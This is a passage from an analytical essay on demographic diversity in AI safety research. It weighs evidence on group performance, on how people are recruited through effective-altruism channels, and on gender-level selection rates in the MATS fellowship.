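*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found that the share of women predicted performance through social perceptiveness. But all 22 studies came from the original researchers and their collaborators, and only about half had been published. An earlier review, *g versus c*, found that every attempt by Woolley's circle to reproduce the single factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed, though only seven of its 19 samples were independent. This pattern is a reason for caution about the whole line of research, although it concerns the factor more than the effect of women.

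*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) independently tested the claim about women. The researchers put 85 Australian university students into 29 groups and found a correlation of −0.17 between the share of women and group performance, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the original result, because they chose their sample size to detect a correlation of about 0.5. If the true correlation were 0.23, a study with 29 groups would detect it only about one time in five.

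Rowe and colleagues also report that Bates and Gupta traced about 80% of the differences in group performance to members' individual IQs, whereas Woolley's team found that individual intelligence mattered little. And according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, many people without a neurological condition score near the top of the eyes test, so it may not distinguish well between them. If so, it is hard to say how much of the effect social sensitivity explains.

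Research on diversity in ordinary workplaces covers far more teams. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combines hundreds of studies. Earlier reviews of this kind had found only weak average effects. Persuasion reported in *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* that the 2024 results contradict both the claim that diversity always improves performance and the claim that it inherently harms it. The same article corrects a popular statistic that diverse teams make better decisions 87% of the time. The study behind that figure compared diverse teams with individuals, so it can't show that diverse teams do better than other teams.

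An average effect near zero could reflect benefits in some teams and harms in others. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* lists conditions that other researchers have proposed as favourable, including equal relationships between members, a balanced mix, and the absence of fault lines, which form where several differences coincide. AI safety organisations may well have a fault line, because the career preferences in the EA Survey suggest that women will be scarcer in research teams than in operations. Gender would then coincide with job and probably with status. Such an organisation could have many women and still get little benefit from them in its research discussions.

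None of these studies looked at AI safety or GCR teams. The closest evidence about research is a finding, also cited there, that scientific papers by mixed-gender teams receive more citations. Citations show that other people used a paper, but they don't show that it was right.

### Subjects that nobody studies

A group can also answer its questions accurately but miss an important one. Alignment researchers suspect that this is happening in their field. In AE Studio's survey, they generally did not think that current research covered the range of plausible approaches well, and some described the community as insular and too dependent on a few influential thinkers.

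A possible example is the idea of stopping or slowing AI development. Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that the field's main texts rarely considered it, though researchers seemed willing to discuss bans on dangerous biology. Futerman, the principal author of the pluralism statement, later suggested that people would have explored a pause much sooner if the same community had debated both geoengineering and AI, though he was talking about a mix of disciplines. By the spring of 2024, more than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, a group that was still overwhelmingly male, supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown. A more diverse field might have reached this view earlier, but the view gained majority support without one.

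AE Studio also compared the men and women in its alignment sample. Women were slightly less likely to see alignment as fundamentally about controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want the field to be multidisciplinary, and slightly less likely to think researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering. AE Studio called these differences meaningful and recommended recruiting more women.

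The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The sample included only about a dozen women, so one changed answer would move their result by about eight percentage points. AE Studio described the project as exploratory and examined many questions, some of which would show a gap between men and women by chance. Its write-up gives no statistical test results for these comparisons.

Women's and men's views on multidisciplinary work also overlapped, despite the gap between them. More than 55% of all respondents, or about 69 people, wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary. Even if every woman was among them, about half of the men must have agreed.

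Values may be a better guide to people's positions than gender. AE Studio found that scores on personality and moral questionnaires predicted alignment researchers' views better than chance. The score for valuing individual liberty was the best predictor of support for a pause. This is modest evidence that the makeup of the field affects its opinions, but counting researchers by sex or race would not reveal the relevant differences.

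The case for experience is more concrete. In *We Have to Include Everyone* (2023), Wells-Jensen and Beard, who are both visually impaired, describe a school drama class that Wells-Jensen visited. The students improvised scenes about a fire breaking out while they were in a living room with a blind companion, and in every scene someone rescued the blind person. But in a real fire the lights may fail and smoke may block the view, so a person used to moving around without sight could be the best guide.

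Wells-Jensen and Beard also ask how a society would recover from a catastrophe that left many survivors injured. By a common rule of thumb, natural disasters injure about three people for every one they kill, and wars injure about nine. If these ratios held for a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, between a third and all of the survivors would be injured, and a recovery plan that assumed an able-bodied workforce would fail. Wells-Jensen and Beard acknowledge that the ratios vary widely. The ratios also come from earthquakes and conflicts, and a famine or pandemic would cause different kinds of harm. The question still deserves more research, which would require people who know how to organise work around impairments.

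The other examples vary in strength. One is an ordinary engineering argument: spacecraft controls that a blind astronaut could operate by touch would also help a sighted crew when the lights failed. In bioethics, disabled people have reason to challenge the transhumanist assumption that it is good to remove human limitations, since their own traits might be the first removed. Many of them say they would rather have respect and accommodation. This argument draws on both their experience and their values, and is partly about legitimacy.

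Wells-Jensen and Beard's claim about forecasting is more speculative. They suggest that living in a world designed for others may encourage the open-mindedness and adaptability that good forecasters tend to have, but as far as they know, nobody has tested this. They also call it a near-universal law that diversity promotes creativity and resilience, which goes well beyond what the research on teams supports.

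In one informal survey, neurodivergence, such as autism or ADHD, and mental health problems were unusually common in parts of the field. If that is right, at least some disabled people are already well represented, yet Wells-Jensen and Beard say that existential risk researchers seldom discuss disability. People with relevant experience therefore also need the time, money and standing to work on what they know. Similarly, none of the AI safety papers examined in *Whose Safety?* named Black communities, and hiring Black researchers to work on existing projects would not necessarily correct that omission.

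### Political aims and the cost of delay

When the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* appeared on an effective altruism forum, one commenter called it insincere. If differences are a strength, he argued, the field should want many more homophobes, Trump supporters and people who favour a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In his experience, people who called for diversity wanted effective altruism to become more like other left-wing movements, and he suspected they also wanted employers to favour some groups over better candidates.

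Futerman rejected the charge of hidden motives and pointed to the range of signatories. He suggested mentoring, wider advertising and outreach in developing countries as ways to increase diversity. He agreed that the community would have to exclude some people, such as racists, but could not yet say where the boundary should be. Another commenter asked for a list of the kinds of diversity that were missing and which of them should stay that way. This is a fair request, because almost everyone agrees that only some differences are useful.

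In AE Studio's survey, only four of about 125 alignment researchers and two of about 250 effective altruists called themselves conservative. Relative to their shares of voters in the United States or Britain, conservatives are far more underrepresented than women. The signatories do not include conservatives in their list of the kinds of people the field lacks. When someone asked how to attract more conservatives, Futerman said that a left–right scale was too simple, though he thought a theory of risk reduction based on the conservative thinker Edmund Burke would be useful.

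The omission shows that people apply these arguments selectively, although bad motives would not make an argument false. Anyone who takes the legitimacy argument seriously has to accept that a representative sample of humanity would include many religious and socially conservative people, some of whose views would dismay the signatories. For accuracy, conservatives are as useful as any other newcomers if their mistakes differ from everyone else's.

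Delay is a separate objection. The signatories admit that a pluralistic field would take time and money to build, have more conflict and be slower to agree on priorities. Those drawbacks are tolerable if the danger is decades away. If AI could cause severe harm within a few years, an organisation may do better to hire the person who can start work now, and a citizens' assembly may finish deliberating after the decision has been made. The forecasting example partly supports this, because replacing a good forecaster with a very poor one made the group much worse.

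But quick agreement is only useful if people agree on the right thing. Alignment researchers in 2024 did not believe that their field was on track to solve its central problem. Such a field has reason to try several approaches at once, even when it is in a hurry, and the quickest way is to bring in people who are already experts in something else. A disaster planner, a political scientist or an engineer who has spent years designing equipment for blind users would need to learn about AI, but would not have to start from nothing.

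## Who hears of the field and applies

A selection committee can choose only among the people who apply, and the applicant pool is already narrow. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women would be equally good at AI safety research. If women are 70% as likely as men to hear of the field, 70% as likely to stay interested once they have, and 70% as likely to apply if interested, then about 34 women apply for every 100 men (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The pool is roughly a quarter female before anyone is rejected, even though the gap at each step is fairly small. The same arithmetic applies to race, nationality or class.

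### Where people first hear of it

The most detailed recruitment figures come from the EA Survey, which covers the wider effective altruism movement. In 2024, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. Men and women differed considerably in how they first heard of it. The last column below is an estimate based on the survey's percentages and its numbers of men and women. Women made up 28% of the men and women combined.

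| First heard through | Men | Women | Women's share of those who did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal contact | 15.2% | 25.5% | about 39% |
| Local or university group | 7.2% | 11.4% | about 38% |
| 80,000 Hours | 14.3% | 19.5% | about 34% |
| Podcast | 8.3% | 4.4% | about 17% |
| LessWrong | 7.7% | 3.6% | about 15% |
| GiveWell, a charity evaluator | 4.9% | 2.3% | about 15% |
| Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander | 9.9% | 3.4% | about 12% |

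Technical AI safety may have had so few women in 2024 partly because it draws more heavily on LessWrong and similar blogs than the rest of effective altruism does. This is a guess, because the survey doesn't link people's first contact to their later jobs. The mix of channels can change, since the share of respondents who had come through LessWrong fell from 39.1% in 2014 to under 10% in 2024.

The gender gap among people who first heard of the movement on a podcast may mostly reflect one show's audience. About half of those 136 people named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*.

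Respondents who were not white were more likely than white respondents to have come through 80,000 Hours (22.4% against 13.4%) or a group (11.6% against 7.5%), and less likely to have come through a podcast (2.9% against 8.6%). 80,000 Hours may matter more to respondents who were not white because people can use a careers website without knowing anyone in the movement. Student groups recruit relatively many women and people of colour, but only at universities that have a group, which are often highly ranked. They could therefore make the field more diverse by gender and race while narrowing the range of educational backgrounds.

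The *EA Survey 2022* had already found that women relied more than men on personal contacts. Among respondents who were women, non-binary or self-described, 30.2% had first heard of the movement this way, compared with 18.4% of men. A friend's recommendation may be especially persuasive to women, or blogs and podcasts may reach few of them. Either way, a woman who doesn't know anyone in the movement is less likely than a similar man to find it.

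These figures describe only people who stayed long enough to answer a survey. If a podcast had equal numbers of female and male listeners but more of the women lost interest, it would appear to reach mostly men. The survey also recruited many respondents through the channels it asks about. 80,000 Hours referred 18.5% of respondents to the questionnaire, and excluding them lowers the organization's share of first contacts from 15.8% to 11.5%.

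### First visits and return visits

*Are men more likely to attend EA London events?* offers rare data on people who did not stay. It uses attendance records for everyone who came to effective altruism events in London between June 2016 and March 2018. Similar numbers of women (481) and men (473) came exactly once, but 31% of the men (208 of 681) came back at least once, compared with 20% of the women (120 of 601). Women made up only 28% of the people who attended four or more events.

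The organisers concluded that they didn't need to advertise differently to attract women. That seems right for London in those years. The gap in return rates may be somewhat exaggerated, because the records start in June 2016, when some of the men had presumably been regulars for years, and regulars are almost certain to come back. The organisers also inferred gender mostly from names.

The records don't support the idea that women stopped attending because their first event was mostly men. The first events of women who never returned averaged 49% women, compared with 45% for women who did return. The type of event mattered more. In 2017, women made up a third of attendees at socials but 45% at talks, reading groups and other events.

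*Why do EA events attract more men than women?* describes two focus groups that one of the organisers then held, one with four men and one with three women, including herself. Both groups mentioned the time required, social discomfort and not feeling clever or well informed enough, and the women stressed time more. All the participants were regular attendees, so they could not say why other people had left.

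One reader of the attendance figures proposed the opposite remedy, arguing that if men are no harder to attract and are more likely to return, organisers should spend more of their effort on attracting men. This assumes that organisers can't change the return rate. One of the organisers replied that recruiting mainly men would miss out on a lot of talent and might be hard to reverse, because women put off now could still think badly of the movement years later.

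### Training, interest and presentation

People's field of study also affects whether they apply, and for which kind of work. In 2024, 719 applicants to two rounds of MATS stated both their gender and their research interests. Interest in interpretability leaned most strongly towards men, and interest in AI governance leaned most strongly towards women. Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, also attracted relatively more women.

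A member of MATS suggested that this reflects the disciplines that people in each subject come from. Men are about 80% of people in software engineering and physics and about 60% in mathematics, while women are about 60% in the humanities. On this account, the imbalance arose at school and university, before people reached the field. A programme that offers mostly interpretability projects would then have a mostly male applicant pool however it advertised, and one that added governance projects would attract more women without becoming any fairer.

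Training probably explains much of the pattern, but cooperative AI fits this account poorly. MATS classes it mainly as theoretical work, and it draws on game theory, which is not a humanities subject. Interest may matter as well. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare men and women with the same degree. If female and male mathematicians chose interpretability equally often, training would be enough to explain the gap. All 719 people had already applied, so their answers can't explain why others did not. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, the share of women and non-binary applicants has grown modestly from cohort to cohort.

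A subject's image can also put people off before they learn what it involves. The best evidence comes from economics. Among American economics undergraduates, men outnumber women by about 2.5 to one, after adjusting for the larger number of women who graduate. Avilova and Goldin (2023), in *What Did UWE Do for Economics?*, report that many students think economics is only about finance, which often deters women and encourages men. At one highly ranked institution, twice as many men as women planned to major in economics before arriving on campus. Mathematical ability had little to do with the choice. Women who took the introductory course but did not major in economics had disproportionately received a grade below A−, while men continued almost regardless of their grade.

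AI safety could easily have the same problem. A lawyer who thinks the field is only about inspecting neural networks has no reason to look for a governance fellowship. Nobody seems to have tested how much this matters. The misconception would be easier to correct than a shortage of female physicists, since it requires only a better description of the field.

### Suggestions from a workshop

People in the effective altruism movement have many theories of their own about why it has so few women. Bakker and Bos collected some in a session at EAGxRotterdam, one of the movement's conferences, in November 2022 and published them as *Bridging EA's Gender Gap* (2023). About 60 people attended, around 40 of them women. In groups of five, they discussed the causes for 15 minutes and what to do about them for another 15.

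Many answers concerned recruitment. Participants suspected that local groups founded by men keep attracting men, and that recruiting among science and engineering students makes this worse. They suggested more female organisers and outreach in subjects that more women study. Some thought the movement should explain better how a social scientist could contribute, pay more attention to causes other than AI, and be more open to feminist scholarship. Others wanted more women in leadership and on stage, coaching for women, or a code of conduct. One proposal was to let women ask men out at events but not let men ask women out.

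This is weak evidence about causes. Everyone in the room had already found the movement and liked it enough to attend a conference, so the discussion left out women who had never heard of it. Some participants had known of it for only a few weeks. Bakker and Bos point out that their own prompts probably influenced the answers, that the groups took hasty notes, and that the published list doesn't show how many people held each view. Such a list is still useful for choosing what to test.

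Workshop participants had the impression that conferences had fewer female keynote speakers. *Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022* reports that 43% of speakers and hosts at the movement's main conferences that year were female or non-binary, well above women's share of the movement. This doesn't quite refute the participants' impression, because keynotes are a small and prominent part of a programme, and regional conferences such as Rotterdam's choose their own speakers. But a conference organiser who relied on the workshop might have tried to fix the gender balance of speakers when it was already fairly good.

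Readers then argued about where the problem lies. One held that the gender ratio can hardly change while the movement draws on a few male-dominated disciplines. Another cited the London attendance figures to argue that recruitment was not the issue. A third pointed out that both could be right. If the women at London's first events had more often studied subjects that effective altruists rarely discuss, that might explain why they didn't return, but nobody had recorded what they studied.

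### People who change career

People in the field say it needs experienced professionals, but many who try to enter find it hard to see how. In 2026, interviewers spoke with 18 people who were seriously trying to move into AI safety, and with seven organisation leaders or recruiters already working there. The career changers had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government, technology and communications. Thirteen people called it the most complicated career move they had ever made.

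Much of the difficulty was in working out what employers wanted. One candidate complained of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Nine candidates did not know which parts of their record mattered. Some job advertisements were hard for specialists to find because they used titles that have no equivalent elsewhere, and others combined several distinct jobs in one. Five people on the hiring side said that questions meant to test a candidate's values really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events the person had attended. Three organisations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from outside.

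Applying also takes a lot of time and money. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most had put hundreds of hours into applications, courses and conferences, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Three said they could afford this but knew others who could not. Unpaid or badly paid entry work favours people with savings or a partner's income, and work trials that require several days in person are harder for people who live far from the main cities. Seven of the 18 no longer felt able to continue.

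A reader with more than 20 years in public health said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. She answered that public health workers constantly have to make decisions with too little information and too few resources. Their experience is also relevant to global catastrophic risk research because the field studies pandemics.

Employers have some reason for caution. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Another had 670 applicants for a single post. The interviews have no comparison group, so they can't show that outsiders do worse than equally able people who came through a fellowship. Most of the career changers volunteered after reading an earlier article about problems with recruitment, which probably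 attracted frustrated people. Their accounts are good evidence that the route is confusing. The write-up doesn't break them down by gender, race or country, so they don't show which demographic groups the route excludes most.

### Introductory courses and groups

Courses and student groups are the field's main tools for reaching new people. The survey's analysts classified 1,196 descriptions of how people first heard of effective altruism to estimate how much deliberate outreach contributes. In 31% of cases, someone in the movement had actively promoted it, for example through an advertisement, a talk or a group. In another 24%, people had come across a book or website that effective altruists had made. In the remaining 45%, they had heard of it from a friend, a newspaper or some other source. Outreach could therefore change the mix of newcomers, though many of them arrive through routes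 that nobody planned.

Online courses seem to be relatively important to women and people who are not white, both minorities in the movement. EA Virtual Programs, a set of free introductory courses, was an important influence for 10.7% of women in the survey and 6.3% of men, and for 12% of respondents who were not white and 5.8% of those who were. If men and women answered the question at the same rate, women made up about 39% of the men and women who credited the courses. Women also named regional conferences more often than men did (19.2% versus 13.2%).

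This is encouraging but doesn't prove that courses diversify the field. People who sign up for an introductory course are already curious, and some would have got involved anyway. The analysts compared many factors at once and warn that some differences were only just statistically significant. Totals such as BlueDot Impact's 7,000 participants don't show who the participants were.

### Trials of summer programmes

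Other fields have tested recruitment programmes with randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who takes part, so that the groups differ only by chance. In *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline*, Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2024) studied three summer programmes at an elite American technical university for high-school students from groups underrepresented in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* gives the sample as 2,084 students. About 35% were Black and 43% Hispanic, and their average maths score was two standard deviations above the national mean.

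Two programmes brought students to campus, one for six weeks and the other for one week, and a third ran mostly online for six months. Six years after leaving school, 52% of students in the control group had a STEM degree, compared with 64% of those offered a place in either residential programme and 55% of those offered a place in the online programme. The difference between the online and control groups is small enough to be chance.

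The university wanted its top-ranked applicants to get something, so it drew lots among them for the three programmes, and drew lots among the rest for the online programme or nothing. This left no top-ranked applicants in the control group, so Cohodes and colleagues had to compare the residential programmes with the control group indirectly, through the online programme, which was in both lotteries. This works if the programmes affect stronger and weaker applicants in much the same way. The researchers' checks suggest that this is roughly true, but the 12-point gain still depends on that assumption, while the 3-point gain does not.

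The programmes seem to have worked mainly by changing where students applied to university. Participants learned more about admissions, applied more ambitiously and went to more selective universities, where more students finish their degrees. The increase in graduation was about what one would predict from the change of university alone. Better study skills and harder school courses contributed little.

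An adult who is considering AI safety has already been to university, so this mechanism can't carry over directly. The nearest equivalent would be practical advice on which programmes exist, what they look for and how ambitious an application should be. The career changers lacked this sort of information. The trial gives some reason to think supplying it could help, though it can't show how much.

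### Trials of role models

Having students meet someone who chose the field is a much cheaper intervention. For *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, Porter and Serra (2020) randomly selected four of ten introductory economics classes at Southern Methodist University in Dallas to hear two successful alumnae speak for 15 minutes each. Two female students had picked the alumnae as the most inspiring speakers from a shortlist of men and women. The visits raised women's likelihood of majoring in economics by about 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 9%, and had no effect on men. Most of the extra women had been planning to study humanities, not other male-dominated subjects.

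A near doubling in the number of female majors after a half-hour visit deserves some suspicion. The visited classes had about 130 women, so 8 percentage points is about ten people. With so few classes, the lottery also produced dissimilar groups, with women making up 38% of students in the visited classes and 51% in the others. Porter and Serra adjusted for this by comparing each group with the same classes a year earlier. In 2025 they registered a follow-up, *The Labor Market Impacts of a College Role Model Intervention*, on whether the visits affected the women's wages.

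A much larger French trial found a smaller effect. Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, studied 19,451 students at 98 high schools in the Paris region. Half of the classes received a one-hour visit from one of 56 women scientists. Among girls in the final year of the science track, the share who went on to selective STEM programmes rose by 3.1 percentage points from 11%, and the share who went on to male-dominated STEM programmes rose by 3.4 points from 17%. Girls who were good at maths accounted for most of these increases. The visits had no detectable effect on students two years below, who were choosing whether to enter the science track.

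Female speakers who worked as scientists at L'Oréal, whose foundation paid for the scheme, influenced girls' choices more than speakers who were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The most effective speakers made scientific careers attractive without dwelling on how few women have them. Talking about the shortage also made students more likely to agree that women dislike science and face discrimination in it. An AI safety group that opens its talk for women with the gender ratio may be making the same mistake.

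Neither trial included male speakers, so it is hard to tell whether the speakers' gender mattered or whether any good speaker would have had the same effect. *The Impacts of Same and Opposite Gender Alumni Speakers* (2023) compares economics lectures that had a male or female alumni speaker with lectures that had none. Male speakers raised the number of men who took a further course by 36%, and female speakers raised the number of women by 40%. If this holds elsewhere, a field whose best-known figures are men may unintentionally attract more men when those figures give interviews.

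Small interventions may also fail to scale. In 2015, Avilova and Goldin randomly chose 20 of 88 American colleges and universities to receive $12,500 each and advice on attracting women to economics. The departments tried information sessions, clubs, female speakers and new course content. The share of women who majored in economics rose relative to the share of men at small liberal arts colleges but not at large universities, probably because the efforts reached too few of their students. AI safety groups are closer in size to a small college department, but the universities they recruit from are often large.

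### Adults choosing a small field

All of these students could change direction easily, and economics and engineering are large subjects with room for anyone who qualifies. By contrast, someone who applies to work in AI safety may have to give up a salary and move to another country for one of a few thousand training places. A talk can make such a person curious, but it can't replace their income. The French results suggest aiming at people who already have the ability and are about to decide, which in AI safety might mean final-year students and doctoral students choosing a thesis topic.

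The trial closest to the field's situation involved women applying for a five-month coding course in Lima and Mexico City. Del Carpio and Guadalupe (2019), in *More Women in Tech?*, showed some potential applicants a message designed to counter the idea that technology is for men. It included a role model, information on earnings and the promise of a network of other women. Application rates doubled. The experiments covered 5,387 people, all from low-income communities, so the women were in a very different position from professionals such as lawyers and physicists.

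The published version of *More Women in Tech?* reports that the message attracted additional women with top cognitive scores but lowered the average score of applicants. Whether that is a problem depends on how many people a programme accepts. Suppose a fellowship with 30 places has 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 are outstanding, and a new message raises the total to 2,000, of whom 80 are outstanding. Even if the average falls, the fellowship can choose from more outstanding people, provided that its staff can identify them among twice as many applications. An organisation that already gets 670 applications for one post may do better to write to particular people, such as women finishing doctorates in machine learning, than to advertise more widely.

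## How applicants and staff are chosen

The best evidence on selection in AI safety comes from MATS (2026), an analysis of applicants to cohorts 6 to 10 of the MATS fellowship. The analysis has no named author and is not on the fellowship's own website, so it needs some confirmation. MATS's official pages match it where they overlap. They give the same size for the summer 2026 cohort and a selection rate of about 4–7%, which is consistent with the analysis's figure of 5.7% for that summer. The official pages do not seem to give selection rates by gender.

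The tables in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* are more reliable than its commentary. For example, the commentary describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, but the table shows that this share fell from 44% to 35%.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS first reviewed applications centrally for Cohort 10, which ran in the summer of 2026. Before that, each stream (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own applications.

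Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation and chose research tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and most of those who advanced to the next stage had high scores. In that stage, applicants applied to particular streams, whose mentors interviewed or tested some of them and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

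| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received an invitation, a test or a ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list. About two thirds of the people who missed out (1,399 of 2,077) did so before any mentor considered them, largely because of a language model's screening or grades. Any check for bias in this process should therefore examine the grading at least as closely as the mentors' decisions.

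For the empirical track, which about three quarters of applicants chose, the total score was:

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Research made up half the total, so an applicant with equal marks in all three areas would lose a fifth of the total for distant experience. This adjustment makes sense if relevant experience predicts good work, but it makes entry harder for the outsiders most likely to bring different knowledge.

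The score alone would also have excluded some people whom mentors wanted. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, MATS let 14 applicants through because of their coding test results, even though their total scores were too low, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who got through normally.

### Selection rates for men and women

The table below shows how many applicants in each cohort passed the mentors' bar. Passing meant an offer in cohort 9 and approximates acceptance in cohorts 7 and 8. Demographic data was not collected for cohort 6. The last column shows women's share of everyone who gave a gender, including non-binary applicants.

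| Cohort | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women's share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 31 of 377 (8.2%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 24.4% |
| 8 | 42 of 597 (7.0%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 27.0% |
| 9 | 45 of 484 (9.3%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 29.3% |
| 10 | 76 of 918 (8.3%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 31.3% |
| All four | 194 of 2,376 (8.2%) | 77 of 989 (7.8%) | 28.8% |

Women did better than men in two cohorts and worse in the other two. Over all four, men's selection rate was 0.4 percentage points higher. The standard error of a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, from groups of size n₁ and n₂, is:

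√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The standard error is 1.02 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 points in men's favour to 1.6 points in women's. Comparing men with women within each cohort and averaging the results also gives a gap of 0.4 points, so differences between the cohorts don't distort the pooled figure. Some people applied more than once, which probably makes the interval slightly too narrow.

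These figures show no sign that MATS favours men, but they can't rule out a moderate bias. Only 8% of applicants succeed, so a gap of two percentage points is large. In relative terms, a woman's chance of success could be anywhere from 26% lower than a man's to 23% higher. The data on non-binary applicants are even less conclusive, because only 70 applied and seven passed.

The rise in women's share of applicants, from 24% to 31%, is unlikely to be due to chance. More women may have applied, or women may have become more willing to state their gender. MATS notes that it can't tell from the data whether the programme caused the change. Women made up 28% of the successful applicants in cohort 10 who gave a gender, about the same as their share of American AI authors and nearly three times their share of AE Studio's 2024 sample of alignment researchers.

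### What equal rates leave open

About 41% of applicants across the four cohorts have no recorded gender, which could change the result. If everyone who passed the bar in cohort 10 received an offer, as in cohort 9, then 107 of the 126 offers went to people who gave a gender. The other 830 or so applicants received 19 offers, a selection rate of 2.3% instead of 7.8%, so those who left the question blank clearly differed in some way.

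Suppose 30% of those 830 were women. If all 19 offers went to men, the selection rate for the whole cohort would be 6.3% for men and 4.4% for women. If they all went to women, it would be 5.1% for men and 7.2% for women. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show that the missing answers matter more than the small gap in the recorded answers.

Equal acceptance rates would not prove equal treatment, even with complete data. If women apply only when they are very sure of themselves, female applicants will be stronger on average than male applicants, and a fair process would accept them at a higher rate. MATS could look for unequal treatment in the ratings that mentors give fellows during the programme. If women are held to a higher standard, those who get in should tend to receive better ratings than the men.

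Track choice, by contrast, could lower women's overall offer rate even if selectors in every track treated them exactly like men. Women lean more towards governance than men do, and 3.8% of applicants who chose the policy track received an offer, compared with 6.4% for the empirical track.

The figures also cover only people who applied. Someone who never got a research job, a good supervisor or time to write a paper because of discrimination would have a weaker application, and MATS could reject it for reasons unrelated to gender. The analysis provides very little evidence about race because most of the groups are small and many applicants in cohort 9 gave no answer.

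### Hiring through trusted colleagues

Applicants to MATS can name two referees, and those who name someone at an AI safety organisation are much more likely to be ranked by mentors. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* shows that mentors in cohort 10 ranked 49 of the 250 applicants with such a referee (19.6%), compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Applicants with an academic referee in AI were also ranked more often than others, but the gap was smaller (11.3% against 7.1%), and those with a referee from an industry outside AI were ranked less often (4.4% against 9.2%).

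Missing records account for some of this gap. Applicants who dropped out or failed early often had no referees on file, and almost none of them succeeded. Excluding them raises the success rate for people without an AI safety referee from 7.2% to 8.9%. Applicants with such a referee have usually worked in the field already, so they would probably have done better anyway. Such a referee is also far from a requirement, since about three quarters of the people whom mentors ranked had none.

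It is also doubtful that these references identify better researchers. In cohort 9, mentors gave the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that having such a referee did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings after accounting for reviewers' scores. The sample is small, but the result doesn't support the paper's recommendation that MATS show mentors more prominently which applicants have an AI safety referee. Doing so would mostly favor applicants who already know someone in the field.

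Agreement with the field's priorities also strongly predicted whether mentors ranked an applicant. MATS asked applicants to rank several AI risks and scored each ranking against a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with that order and 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. MATS has good reason to want people who understand the risks, but screening for agreement would also remove well-informed people who disagree about which risks matter most. Groups need some members like that to improve their average judgement.

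MATS found in interviews with hiring managers that employers rely on personal knowledge of candidates even more than fellowships do. This makes sense for a single employer, but it can preserve a gender imbalance across the field even if nobody prefers men.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 of them women, and needs to hire 100 more. The candidates are equally good, and 40% of them are women. If employers ignore connections, about 40 of the new researchers will be women, and women's share of the field will rise to 30%. Now suppose 75 of the posts go to people existing researchers recommend, and everyone recommends someone of their own sex. Only 15 of those 75 will be women, plus 10 of the other 25, so women's share will rise only to 22.5%. If the field doubles again in the same way, women will make up about 25% of it, compared with 35% if employers ignore connections.

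People do recommend colleagues of the other sex, so the real effect must be weaker. Relatively many women also first heard of effective altruism through personal contact, which suggests that the networks are not closed to them. No one seems to have measured who recommends whom in AI safety. The same arithmetic would apply to nationality or university, where the assumption that people mostly recommend others like themselves may be more accurate, because people in different countries rarely work together by chance.

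One remedy suggested in the interviews is for mentors to write a standard evaluation of every fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. Employers who had never met the mentor could then compare fellows. This would help fellows who know few employers, but not people who could not get a fellowship. The evaluations may also convey less than they seem to, because the four ratings in MATS's existing evaluations are so closely correlated that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation.

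### Anonymous applications

Removing names from applications is the most obvious way to stop employers from discriminating at the first stage. Its record in trials is mixed.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a French trial in which the public employment service randomly sent firms either anonymous or ordinary CVs. Firms that received anonymous CVs became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The paper offers two explanations. Firms were free to refuse, so those that took part probably already treated minority candidates well, and anonymity stopped them from doing so. Recruiters also seem to judge an employment gap more leniently when they know that the person belongs to a minority and may have had fewer opportunities, and an anonymous CV hides that information.

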